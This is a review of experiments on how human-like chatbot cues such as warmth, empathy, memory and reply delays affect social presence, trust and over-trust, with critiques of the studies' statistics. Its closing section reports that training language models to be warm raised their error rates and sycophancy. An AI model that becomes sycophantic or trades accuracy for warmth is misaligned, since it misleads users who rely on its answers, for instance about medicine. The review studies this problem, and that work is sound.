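Informal wording suits some topics better than others. Cox (2024), in *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging*, had a chatbot help 187 people look for life insurance. The chatbot asked how likely they would be to tell it their income, credit score or medical history. For medical history, people considered formal wording more competent and appropriate than casual wording. In a second experiment, 156 people discussed flossing with a chatbot. Those who didn't floss daily gave more specific and practical answers to the formal version.

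Making a health chatbot sound casual so that it seems more present may also make it seem less competent and lead users to tell it less, though neither finding is about social presence.

Emoji usually come with other cues. When Tsai and Chuan tried out their materials, they compared a restrained Red Bull chatbot with one that used emoji, asked how the user's day was going, shared funny memes and addressed people by name. Social presence averaged 4.11 out of 7 for the sociable version and 2.61 for the restrained one, a d of more than 1, which is very large for changes in conversational manner. But the sociable chatbot also did more. It offered to cheer people up and remembered their names, while the restrained one asked for a name and never used it. Emoji may therefore account for little of the difference in social presence.

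### Claims of feeling and experience

People tend to become closer when they tell each other about their feelings. *Dialoging Resonance* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a chatbot can produce a similar effect by "disclosing" feelings of its own. The chatbot combined prepared sentences with replies from an early dialogue model, so it was less capable than current systems. It talked to 372 people about films and the COVID-19 pandemic.

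Liang and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four versions of a chatbot. The factual version claimed only experiences, such as "I remember watching Titanic". The second version added opinions, and the emotional version added both opinions and feelings, such as finding good films relaxing after a long day's work. The fourth version matched the level of disclosure the user had reached.

People rated the emotional version as warmer than the factual one in both conversations (d of about 0.35). They also wrote more after emotional messages. In the conversation about films, their replies averaged 8.9 words after an emotional message and 6.7 after a factual one.

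The effect on human-likeness is much less certain. The emotional chatbot didn't score significantly higher than the factual one in either conversation. The difference was significant only when Liang and colleagues pooled the two conversations, and their test treated each person's two ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The emotional chatbot also wrote longer messages, so length may have contributed to all of these differences.

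A claim that can't be true may also remind users that the speaker is a machine. When the chatbot told one participant that it had been stuck at its house for a week, the participant answered, "I didn't know chatbots had a house!"

### References to earlier conversations

When a chatbot brings up something the user told it last week, it gives evidence that it processed the message. *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (Cox, Lee and Ooi, 2023) compared three ways of referring to earlier conversations. In the study, 169 people talked to a scripted chatbot once a week for three weeks about flossing. One version referred to earlier conversations only in general terms, another quoted users word for word, and a third paraphrased them, for example "Last week you said that your teeth hurt".

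By the third week, people agreed more strongly that the chatbot "seemed engaged in our discussion" if it had quoted or paraphrased them than if they had used the general version. The published statistics imply an effect size (d) of about 0.6 for paraphrasing and 0.4 for quoting. Both versions also seemed more intelligent than the general one, but people were no more interested in continuing to use them.

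People whose words the chatbot repeated exactly were also more concerned that it was collecting too much personal information. This was the only one of six privacy questions with a clear difference. The average answer to each question was below the midpoint of the scale, perhaps because few people consider flossing a sensitive subject. People could well react more strongly if a chatbot quoted their account of a divorce.

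Cox and colleagues describe the three versions as having different levels of social presence, but they didn't ask participants whether they felt they were with someone. Their question about engagement is closest to the attention part of the Networked Minds questionnaire, on which even a cold chatbot can score high.

Users may also be less impressed by memory now that they expect it. In Sievers and Russwinkel's 2026 experiment, the robot that remembered its first conversation with each person didn't seem any more attentive in the second. But the experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest effect, and the robot may not have mentioned the earlier conversation as pointedly as Cox and colleagues' chatbot did.

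### A pause before the reply

Gnewuch and colleagues tested whether people feel more social presence when a chatbot takes a moment to reply. Their phone-plan chatbot replied instantly to 67 of the 202 participants and after a delay to the other 135. The delay was always 2.3 seconds for 63 of these participants. For the other 72, it averaged about the same but was longer for more complex messages. The table shows three examples of these variable delays.

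| User's message | Chatbot's reply | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hello" | "Hi! How can I help you?" | 0 milliseconds |
| "I paid about 32 €" | A question about minutes spent on calls last month | 1,892 milliseconds |
| A request for help finding a new plan | A request for details of the current plan | 3,567 milliseconds |

The fixed and variable delays had similar effects, so Gnewuch and colleagues combined them. They measured social presence with the five statements about human warmth and contact.

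The delay raised social presence by 0.70 points on the seven-point scale among the 92 participants who had never used a chatbot before, but lowered it by about 0.51 among the 110 who had. The average effect across all 202 participants was an increase of about 0.04. If Gnewuch and colleagues hadn't asked about experience, they would probably have concluded that delays make no difference.

Perhaps novices take a pause as a sign that someone is reading and typing, while experienced users know that software can answer at once and see only a slow program. The experiment can't confirm this, because people who had used chatbots may have differed from the others in ways besides experience. The result for experienced users is borderline, since the published standard errors imply that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −1.0 to 0. But it is the more relevant result today, because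 far more people have now used a chatbot.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested much longer delays with OpenAI's GPT-4o in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They asked 240 Americans who already used AI assistants at least monthly to complete three writing or advice tasks with its help. The first word of each answer appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the participant's group. People rated the answers as more thoughtful after the longer waits: 5.76 out of 7 at 2 seconds, 6.09 at 9 and 6.11 at 20. The difference between 2 and 9 seconds was about 0.3 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Trust in the information didn't differ significantly between the groups.

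Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% described it as the AI thinking or processing. About 45% said the delay made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem.

These experienced users responded well to a wait, but this doesn't contradict Gnewuch and colleagues' result, because Tan and colleagues didn't measure social presence. A person can believe that a system is working hard on an answer without feeling human warmth from it. The tasks also differed, and a pause makes more sense when someone has asked for help with a difficult decision than when they have just typed the amount of their phone bill.

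People may judge a slow agent more harshly when they can compare it with a faster one. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), participants tried agents with different delays, and most said they would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest. Each of Tan and colleagues' participants, by contrast, experienced only one delay. Users may take a nine-second wait as a sign of careful thought until they try an agent that answers just as well in two seconds.

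### From delay to presence to use

Gnewuch and colleagues also asked people whether they intended to use the chatbot to find a phone plan. To test whether social presence explained any effect of the delay on this intention, they used mediation, a statistical model in which one variable affects another through a third. The part of the effect that passes through social presence is called the indirect effect, and it is the product of two steps:

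indirect effect = effect of delay on presence × effect of presence on intention

| | Delay to presence | Presence to intention | Indirect effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Experienced users | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.15 |

For novices, the delay raised social presence by 0.70 points, and each extra point of presence went with 0.64 more points of intention, which multiplies to an increase of 0.45 points in intention. For experienced users, the delay lowered presence, and presence was more weakly linked to intention, so the product is a decrease of 0.15 points.

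In both groups, people who felt more presence were keener to use the chatbot. The indirect effect changes sign only because the delay increased presence in one group and reduced it in the other. A designer who knew only that presence is associated with intention to use the chatbot might slow it down for everyone and lose some regular users.

### Why the second step is uncertain

Participants were randomly assigned to wait or not, so the table's first column estimates the effect of the delay itself. The 0.64 means that novices who reported more social presence also reported a stronger intention to use the chatbot. Because social presence was not randomly assigned, there are several possible reasons for this association.

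Presence may have made people want to use the chatbot, or satisfaction with the phone plan may have raised both ratings. People who had already decided that the chatbot was useful may also have described it more warmly as a result. Finally, participants answered both sets of questions in one questionnaire, on the same scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some people tend to agree with any statement, and this alone would make the two scores rise together.

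If satisfaction with the plan raised both presence and intention, the model could yield estimates of 0.64 for the second step and 0.45 for the indirect effect even if presence had no influence on intention.

A safer test is to compare intention directly between the novices who waited and those who didn't, since they were assigned to the two groups at random. The model's estimate of the delay's direct effect on intention, meaning any effect that doesn't pass through presence, is −0.11. Adding this to the indirect effect through presence gives a total effect for novices of 0.45 − 0.11 = 0.34. However, the 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from −0.56 to 0.35, so even if the 0.45 were exactly right, the total could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that a delay made novices feel more presence, but it leaves open whether the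 delay made them more willing to use the chatbot.

Mediation analysis is least informative when the mediator is nearly the same as the outcome. Tsai and Chuan tested whether finding a chatbot entertaining explains why people would recommend the brand's website. The two ratings correlated at 0.90, so they may both have measured how much people enjoyed the experience. If so, using one rating to explain how a cue affects the other is nearly circular.

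Tsai and Chuan also cite Konya-Baumbach and colleagues (2023) as evidence that a stronger sense of social presence can improve interactions with shopping chatbots. A mediation model of that kind has the same weakness if shoppers rate both presence and the outcome after a single chat.

Researchers can't randomly assign people to feel social presence, but they can strengthen the evidence that it affects intention. For example, they could raise presence in unrelated ways, giving some people a chatbot that makes small talk and others one with a better memory. If intention rose in proportion to presence each time, it would be harder to attribute the result to something peculiar to one cue. They could also record whether people return to the chatbot a week later, which doesn't depend on how they use a rating scale.

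### When cues clash

A cue's effect can depend on what accompanies it. Tsai and Chuan ran their main experiment in Taiwan in late 2019 with 168 participants. The scripted Red Bull chatbot appeared either as Xiao-Luo, with a human face, or as the brand's chatbot, with a picture of the product. Each version wrote in either the sociable or the restrained manner. For example, when a user enjoyed a video, the restrained chatbot answered "great", while the sociable one wrote "Yaaay! You're making me blush".

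With the human name and face, warmth ratings averaged 3.09 out of 7 for the restrained manner and 4.46 for the sociable manner. With the brand's name and picture, the manner did not significantly affect warmth. One explanation is that a human name and face lead people to expect human manners, so a curt reply disappoints them, while they expect little warmth from a drink brand in the first place.

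But a clash between name and manner can't be the whole explanation. Even the sociable Xiao-Luo, whose name, face and manner all matched, was rated less warm than the chatbots with the brand's name and picture, which averaged 5.33. Participants may have disliked Xiao-Luo's face or liked the product. Some mismatches may also be enjoyable. The sociable manner made the chatbot significantly more entertaining only when it had the brand's identity, raising the average rating from 5.13 to 5.97. Tsai and Chuan suggest that people were amused by such sociable messages from an obvious machine.

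In an experiment by Park and colleagues, which Freire and colleagues summarise, language that expressed shared feeling made an agent seem more human-like and more present when it was clearly a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. In Tsai and Chuan's experiment, by contrast, friendlier wording increased warmth only when the agent had a human name and face. The studies used different wording and measured different qualities, so both results may be right, but they show that human-like cues do not always work best together.

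For the same reason, the railway can't test a name in one experiment and a friendly manner in another and add up the results. It would need to test four versions of its chatbot, with and without the name in each manner. Estimating how much the manner changes the name's effect also takes about four times as many passengers as estimating the name's average effect with the same precision. Tsai and Chuan had only about 42 people for each version, so their averages for particular combinations are fairly rough.

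## Effects of a warm, empathic or competent style

The railway could adjust its chatbot's replies one cue at a time or give the chatbot a general instruction, such as "be warm and supportive". Developers put such instructions in a system prompt, which is text that a language model receives before the conversation starts and that users don't normally see. The model applies the instruction to every reply, including replies to questions that no designer foresaw.

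An experimenter who replaces "I" with "the system" knows exactly what has changed, but an instruction to be warm doesn't specify what should change. When the 9:40 isn't running, a model with the instruction above might apologise, but it might also write twice as much, ask whether the passenger has a connection to catch and mention that she can claim a refund. If passengers then trust the chatbot more, they may be responding to the refund information rather than the warmth. Training a model to be warm can also make its answers less reliable.

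### A friendly guide and a curt one

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) compared two system prompts for NAVI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They asked 312 Americans to imagine arriving in an unfamiliar capital without a phone or documents. Participants had eight minutes to find out from NAVI which of 15 buildings on a map was their embassy. One prompt called for "warm, helpful, and polite" replies, the other for replies that were "direct, brief, curt, and to the point". Both prompts used the same route. Another 158 people clicked through written directions instead of using a chatbot.

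| Result | Friendly NAVI | Direct NAVI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the conversation (19 to 133) | 101.9 | 95.9 |
| Chose the right building | 76% | 62% |
| Conversation felt natural and human-like (1 to 7) | 5.12 | 4.92 |
| NAVI helped effectively (1 to 7) | 6.16 | 5.98 |
| Would have preferred to ask a human (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 3.94 |

Only the differences in satisfaction (d = 0.36) and in finding the embassy were statistically significant. With about 156 people per version, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.32. Friendliness may therefore have had a small effect on human-likeness that the experiment missed, but a large effect is unlikely.

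The satisfaction score comes from 19 statements that psychologists wrote for conversations between people. Some, such as "NAVI genuinely wanted to get to know me", almost describe a friendly manner, so a friendly chatbot should score higher on them even if users don't enjoy the conversation more. The answers had a reliability of 0.71, which for a questionnaire this long implies an average correlation of only about 0.11 between pairs of answers, so the total probably mixes several different impressions.

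Tone may not be what helped people find the embassy either, because the two prompts also called for different help. Friendly NAVI had instructions to respond to confusion by repeating the directions from the beginning and making sure the user understood. Direct NAVI had instructions not to suggest any follow-up or clarification. Derner and colleagues suggest that friendliness encouraged people to keep working at the task. But users of the two versions sent about the same number of messages, so better help is the likelier explanation.

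The people with written directions did best. Derner and colleagues think that holding a conversation took extra effort, but the reason may simply be that the written directions included every detail, such as the right castle having four towers and not two. Both versions of NAVI gave such details only to users who asked. The result is therefore poor evidence that chatbots make bad guides, since a person who held back the same details would probably have done badly too.

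### Warmth and competence

Psychologists have found that people judge one another largely on warmth (friendly intent) and competence (ability). In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied both qualities in a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each quality had a minimal, medium and maximal level, which gave nine combinations. Each of 58 participants had two exchanges with every combination and, after each pair, answered single-item questions such as "How human-like did you perceive the chatbot?" Another 57 people did the same with versions that varied in empathy. All 115 knew they were talking to an AI.

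The table shows how much the average rating changed, on a seven-point scale, as warmth or competence rose from its minimal level.

| Rating | Warmth, to medium | Warmth, to maximal | Competence, to medium | Competence, to maximal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-likeness | +1.02 | +1.31 | not significant | not significant |
| Trust | +0.54 | +0.60 | +1.97 | +2.31 |
| Usefulness | +0.67 | +0.53 | +2.56 | +3.02 |
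| Similarity to the user | +0.84 | +1.03 | +0.71 | +0.77 |
| Frustration | −0.67 | −0.74 | −1.95 | −2.16 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had no significant effect on this. Competence affected trust almost four times as much as warmth did. Most of each gain came between the minimal and medium levels, and going from medium to maximal warmth made no significant difference to human-likeness or trust. A company could therefore change people's impressions more by making a rude chatbot civil than by making a friendly one even warmer.

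Competence had a large effect on trust, but the less competent versions probably also gave worse answers. Participants rated the minimally competent versions about three points less useful than the maximally competent ones. Someone who gets a useless answer about American history has a good reason to trust the chatbot less, so the experiment doesn't show how much trust a chatbot would gain by sounding competent while giving the same information. The smaller effect of warmth on trust is also hard to interpret, because the system prompt listed "trustworthiness" among the traits that make up warmth.

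Participants rated the maximally competent versions of the chatbot 0.86 points warmer than the minimally competent ones, so they didn't judge warmth and competence independently. This may be because a useful answer seems considerate, or because the model also became curt when told to be incompetent. Kadambi and colleagues write that friendliness without competence made the chatbot seem less human, but their test for an effect of the combination was not significant (p = 0.15).

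The published effect sizes understate these results. The paper gives a d of 0.40 for the effect of maximal warmth on human-likeness. If this were an ordinary Cohen's d, the standard deviation would have to be about 3.3, but ratings from 1 to 7 can't have a standard deviation above 3. The figure matches the test statistic divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom. A conventional d would be larger, and the 0.40 isn't comparable with the d of 0.36 for satisfaction with NAVI.

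The participants were mostly students, all native English speakers, and their average age was just under 21. Older people may respond differently, since ratings of GPT-4o's human-likeness varied with age in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' survey of ten countries.

### Why warmth mattered more in one experiment than in the other

Kadambi and colleagues found a clear effect of warmth on human-likeness, while Derner and colleagues found no difference between their friendly and direct versions. One likely reason is that each of Kadambi and colleagues' participants met all nine versions of the chatbot, so they could notice the contrast between cold and kind replies. Each NAVI user met only one version and could compare it only with other chatbots.

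The size of the difference between styles also varied. A chatbot with minimal warmth may well be colder than one that is just brief, and most of the effect comes from raising warmth above that minimal level. Direct NAVI already scored 4.92 out of 7 for being natural and human-like, which left less room for improvement.

Most people use a chatbot in one style at a time, so the NAVI experiment is the better guide to what a new customer would think of the railway's chatbot. The other experiment is more relevant to what regular passengers would notice if the railway suddenly changed the style.

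### Two kinds of empathy

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person thinks, feels or wants, from affective empathy, which is sharing that person's feelings. A chatbot can express either kind in words, whether or not it feels anything. If a passenger writes that she will miss her noon connection without the 9:40 train, the chatbot can express cognitive empathy by replying "You need to be there by noon, so here is a train that still makes it", or affective empathy by replying "Oh no, I'm so upset for you".

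Kadambi and colleagues varied the two kinds separately for their other 57 participants. The table shows how much each rating changed between the minimal and maximal levels.

| Rating | More affective empathy | More cognitive empathy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-likeness | +0.49 | +0.37 |
| Trust | not significant | +0.50 |
| Usefulness | not significant | +0.87 |
| Perceived affective empathy | +0.90 | not significant |
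| Perceived cognitive empathy | +0.46 | +0.31 |
| Perceived warmth | +1.31 | +0.32 |
| Perceived competence | not significant | +0.80 |

Kadambi and colleagues found that both kinds of empathy made the chatbot seem a little more human, but only cognitive empathy raised trust. As with warmth, increasing either kind beyond the medium level had no significant further effect on human-likeness or trust.

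The lower half of the table can also be read another way. The instruction to show more cognitive empathy mainly changed perceived competence and usefulness. It hardly changed how well people thought the chatbot understood them, and the instruction to show more affective empathy changed that slightly more. The system prompt described cognitive empathy as understanding the other person's perspective "to achieve their goals", so the model may have given more practical answers. If so, trust rose for much the same reason as it did with competence. The affective instruction raised perceived warmth more than perceived affective empathy. The experiment may therefore have varied friendliness and helpfulness a second time, more weakly.

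The finding that affective empathy did not affect trust is easier to interpret. People noticed the shared feeling, rating it 0.90 points higher, but did not trust the chatbot more. The estimate is also fairly precise, so an effect as large as that of cognitive empathy is unlikely.

Empathic replies tend to contain other human-like cues, especially the word "I". Isobe and Shimada varied the two separately in *言語的共感表現と擬人化がAI対話の共感的印象に与える影響*, a Japanese paper on empathic wording and anthropomorphism. Each of 300 people read an AI's answer to someone who wanted advice in a workplace or educational setting. The answer was written with or without empathy, and with or without the first person. Empathy and first-person wording each made the AI seem more empathic, and the two effects were additive.

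Cohn and colleagues found no effect of "I" on human-likeness or related qualities. First-person wording may matter more when someone has asked for advice about a problem. It may also affect how empathic an AI seems without making it seem more human overall. Isobe and Shimada found no sign that the effect of "I" depended on whether the answer was empathic, which makes it less likely that "I" works only when a feeling follows it.

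### A pessimistic fundraiser

Users don't always perceive the style that a system prompt specifies. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts for "Alex", a fundraiser for a fictional wildlife charity that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alex's eight versions combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and rational or emotional reasoning. Before the main experiment, 193 people chatted with one version each and tried to identify its style. They got the attitude right 89% of the time and the reasoning 74%, but the manner only 59%. When Alex was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than one in four people recognised the submissiveness, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident.

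The styles also differed in content. The prompts instructed pessimistic versions of Alex to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope, while optimistic versions described successes. Rational versions cited statistics, and emotional ones told personal stories.

In the main experiment, 360 people from the EU and the UK, all of whom had given to charity before, chatted with one version of Alex for three minutes. They then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate and rated Alex on several aspects of trust:

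- Pessimistic versions scored 0.22 points lower than optimistic ones for general trust and 0.37 points lower for competence.
- Rational versions scored 0.36 points higher than emotional ones for competence, with no difference in general trust.
- Submissive versions scored 0.21 points higher than authoritative ones for benevolence, but this result is borderline (p = 0.05).

Style made no significant difference to how much empathy people felt for the charity's cause, and donations didn't differ significantly between the eight versions. Pessimistic versions raised slightly more money than optimistic ones, but the difference was only borderline significant and accounted for about 1% of the variation in donations. Many people probably didn't notice the authoritative language, so its lack of effect on donations is weak evidence that such language makes no difference.

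People who trusted Alex gave more. Each extra point of trust went with another €0.97, and each extra point of perceived competence with another €0.92. If these perceptions caused the donations at those rates, pessimistic versions should have raised about €0.55 less than optimistic ones:

0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92 ≈ 0.55

Instead, the pessimistic versions raised about as much or a little more. One explanation is that people who already cared about wildlife both liked Alex better and gave more, in which case changing their opinion of Alex would have had little effect on how much they gave. Another is that pessimism lowered trust but encouraged giving in some other way. Genç and colleagues favour the second explanation. They found that the pessimistic versions left people in a worse mood and suggest that people gave money to feel better, though they didn't test this.

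### Which perceptions change dependably

The system prompt most strongly affects perceived warmth and competence, the perceptions closest to its instructions. Kadambi and colleagues' participants rated the maximally warm versions 2.83 points warmer than the minimally warm ones and could tell all three levels of warmth apart. They could also tell the three levels of competence apart, with a difference of 2.97 points between the highest and lowest, although the quality of the answers probably changed as well. Human-likeness responded about half as strongly to warmth, and with NAVI the effect was too small to detect.

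Trust depends more on whether answers are useful than on whether they are friendly. People should respond this way, as long as they can tell a useful answer from a useless one. A student asking about relationships or history often can, at least roughly, but a patient asking about an unfamiliar drug may not be able to.

There is less evidence about social presence, because none of these experiments used a questionnaire for it. Komura and Nomura (2023) did measure it for two conversational styles, in a conference poster titled *Does the conversational style of a chatbot influence user self-disclosure?* According to Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, the styles differed in social presence and in some features of the language people used to disclose things about themselves, but not in the other measures. Tamai and Dan don't give the direction or size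 of these differences, so their summary supports only the claim that style can affect social presence. The best evidence that a friendlier manner increases it still comes from Tsai and Chuan's comparison of a sociable and a restrained Red Bull chatbot, but the two differed in more than manner.

### How task and topic change the effect

The topic of a conversation can make a chatbot seem more human, largely independently of its style. Kadambi and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a factual topic (biology or nineteenth-century American history) or a personal one (healthy living or relationships). Human-likeness averaged 4.09 for personal topics and 3.32 for factual ones in the group that rated warmth and competence, and 3.92 and 3.24 in the empathy group. Switching from a factual to a personal topic had more than half the effect of raising warmth from minimal to maximal. One possible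 reason is that people usually get relationship advice from friends but learn facts about biology from textbooks.

The topic of conversation had no significant effect on trust, usefulness or perceived competence. People thought the chatbot seemed more human when they talked to it about relationships, but they didn't think it was better informed.

Kadambi and colleagues found that ratings were higher on average for personal topics. They describe these topics as amplifying the effects of style, but that would require a wider gap between warm and cold versions for relationships than for biology. Their comparison does not show this, and adding topic to their statistical models explained little further variation. Whether warmth matters more in personal conversations remains open.

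The task also limits how users can respond to an agent's style. Komura and Nomura's styles affected how people wrote about themselves, but NAVI's friendliness didn't lead users to write longer or more positive messages. Someone with eight minutes to find an embassy has little to disclose and little reason to be friendly.

On some topics, people want warmth even when they value efficiency. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design of a culturally tailored breast cancer screening outreach chatbot intervention* (2026) compared polite and direct versions of a chatbot that presented itself as a doctor or a peer. In open comments, people described the chatbot as warm, caring or friendly in 25 of 191 responses to the polite versions (13%), 13 of 176 responses to the direct versions (7%) and 2 of 109 responses in a control group (2%). The difference between the polite and direct versions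 could be due to chance (p of about 0.07), but the difference between the polite versions and the control group is unlikely to be.

These comments are useful because people chose their own words, without a rating scale that might have suggested "warm" to them. Many people in all groups praised the chatbot for being straightforward. Those who got the direct style also called it informative but not personal, and wanted a friendlier introduction. One person in the control group thought it could at least have started with "Hi" or "Hello". But people in every group, including those who got the polite versions, found the chatbot impersonal, especially when they mentioned breast cancer and wanting to talk to a human.

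## How human-likeness bears on trust and over-trust

A passenger has good reason to trust a railway's chatbot more if it gives better answers, but if she trusts it more only because it sounds friendly, she may believe a wrong answer and take the wrong train. Critics of human-like design expect this unearned trust to grow as chatbots seem more like people. Few experiments have tested that directly, partly because researchers usually measure how much people trust a chatbot, not whether they trust it too much.

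### Why a trust rating can't reveal over-trust

Trust is a user's willingness to depend on an agent. Researchers measure it with ratings, such as answers to "How much do you trust the AI system?", or with choices in which people can lose something. Reliance is acting on what the agent says. Over-trust is trust or reliance greater than the agent's reliability warrants, so detecting it requires knowing how often the agent is right.

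Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about trains, 80 of them correctly. Anna and Ben each see all 100 answers and decide which ones to act on.

| | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers followed | 76 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong answers followed | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Share of wrong answers followed | 16 / 20 = 80% | 6 / 20 = 30% |
| Share of right answers rejected | 4 / 80 = 5% | 10 / 80 = 12.5% |

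Anna follows 92 answers and Ben 76, so Anna would probably give the chatbot a higher trust rating. But she also follows four out of five wrong answers. Her decisions are correct 80 times (76 right answers followed and 4 wrong ones rejected), which is no better than if she had followed every answer. Ben's are correct 84 times, although he rejects six more right answers than Anna does. His caution is worthwhile if following a wrong answer means missing the last train home and rejecting a right one means spending a minute checking the timetable.

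Now suppose the railway makes the chatbot warmer, and Ben follows six more answers than before. His trust rating could rise by the same amount whether those answers are right or wrong. If all six are right, he gains useful information and makes no new mistakes, but if all six are wrong, he makes twice as many mistakes as before.

To measure over-trust, researchers need to know which of a chatbot's answers are wrong and count how many of those answers people follow. Comparing how often people follow the chatbot with how often it is right isn't enough. If 80 of its 100 answers are right, someone who follows 80 at random will match its accuracy but still follow about 16 of the 20 wrong ones.

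### A trust game in six countries

The largest of these experiments on human-like design measured trust but not over-trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues followed their ten-country survey with an experiment on 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants knew they were chatting with a language model, which was again GPT-4o. The researchers varied two sets of cues independently, which gave four versions of the chatbot.

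| Cues | Less human-like | More human-like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | A robot emoji as its picture; quick, consistent replies in a neutral tone | A human emoji and a name such as Alex; informal words and emoji; replies that vary in speed and length |
| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathic, with friendly follow-up questions and a personality adapted to the user |

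The version with both sets of human-like cues scored 0.39 points higher on the five-point "humanlike" scale than the version with neither. Human-like design alone added 0.20 points and sociability alone added 0.18. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two, so on average neither set of cues strengthened or weakened the effect of the other. People also sent more messages to the most human-like version than to the least (d = 0.25), perhaps partly because the most human-like version wrote more itself.

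The researchers then measured trust with a game. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The points they sent tripled, and the AI decided how many to give back. Someone who sent 50 points would keep 50, and the AI would receive 150. If the AI returned half of those, the participant would finish with 125 points, but if it returned nothing, they would finish with 50.

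People entrusted almost the same amount to the most and the least human-like versions (d = 0.002). A non-significant difference often means only that a study was too small, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a d of 0.20 or more in either direction, and they did. With about 600 people per version, the true d is probably no more than about 0.11 in either direction. Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no difference by between 12 and 35 to 1.

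Rated trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest this is because the human-like versions didn't seem any more intelligent or competent. That may not be the whole explanation, since people rated the most human-like version as warmer, and Kadambi and colleagues found that both warmth and competence predict trust.

### What the trust game leaves out

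People in the game had to guess whether the AI would share its points, not whether its answers were true. A passenger could believe a chatbot's answers about trains without trusting it to share money. The researchers had also told participants that the AI would try to maximise its own points, which is a good reason to send it little, however pleasant the conversation was.

The experiment also didn't count how many wrong answers people accepted. Its results support the claim that human-like design didn't raise trust on average, which is narrower than Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' claim that such design in everyday conversations "did not produce the hypothesized harms of over-trust". The experiment couldn't have revealed whether some participants already trusted the chatbot too much.

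The conversations were also short text chats about everyday matters such as food. Human-likeness might affect trust more when someone asks about a diagnosis, hears a voice or returns to the same agent every day for a year. All four versions used GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so even the plainest version may have seemed fairly human. The researchers wrote their analysis plan in advance, but an upload problem kept them from registering it before they collected the data.

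An average over six countries could hide opposite effects in individual countries. In Brazil, human-like design increased users' trust ratings, their willingness to use the AI again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, a human-like but unsociable version lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice something inauthentic because they are familiar with human-like machines. Alternatively, a chatbot with a human name and emoji but no warmth may be unappealing in itself.

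The researchers describe these results as exploratory, with good reason. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d was as large as 0.40. It also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would be significant by chance even if the design made no difference anywhere. The Brazilian results all point the same way, as do the Japanese ones, but this is weaker support than it seems, because someone who likes a chatbot will tend to say that they trust it, want to use it again and could imagine it as a friend.

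### Belief in answers read aloud

Cohn and colleagues asked more directly whether people believe what a system tells them. Participants rated how human-like the system was and how accurate each answer was. They also said how risky it would be to rely on the answer if it were wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere.

People who also heard the answers in a computer-generated voice rated them as more accurate than people who only read them did, even though the information was the same. A follow-up study, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested the same cues on 1,530 American adults from four generations. According to Google Research's summary, the voice again raised both anthropomorphism and perceived accuracy, and its effect didn't depend on the listener's generation.

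In the original experiment, however, the voice had no general effect on how risky people thought it would be to rely on the answers, how many answers they intended to check, or how trustworthy they found the system overall. If people check as often as before, believing the answers a little more may do no harm.

The effect of "I" depended on the topic. When the system used the word, people rated its answers about medications as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but its answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" makes a system sound like an expert when it gives detailed facts about drugs but like someone with an opinion when it gives career advice. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results. Neither the original experiment nor the follow-up found a general effect of "I" on accuracy ratings.

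People who found the system more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. This correlation is poor evidence that human-likeness causes trust, because competence was one of the five qualities in the anthropomorphism score. Someone who thought the answers were good would tend to rate the system highly on both measures. The voice is a better test because the researchers assigned it at random. However, it made the system seem only slightly more human, so a small effect on overall trust could have gone undetected.

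None of this establishes over-trust. Participants never had to act on an answer, and Cohn and colleagues didn't compare how much participants believed right answers with how much they believed deliberately wrong ones. If participants underrated the system at first, a voice may have made their opinion of it more accurate.

### Warm models that make more errors

Over-trust can also grow when an agent becomes less reliable and the user's trust stays the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training a model to be warm can make it less reliable. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged, and then trained five language models, including GPT-4o, to write in the same style.

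The researchers asked the original and the warm models the same questions. The table shows how much the error rate rose after the warmth training.

| Type of question | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

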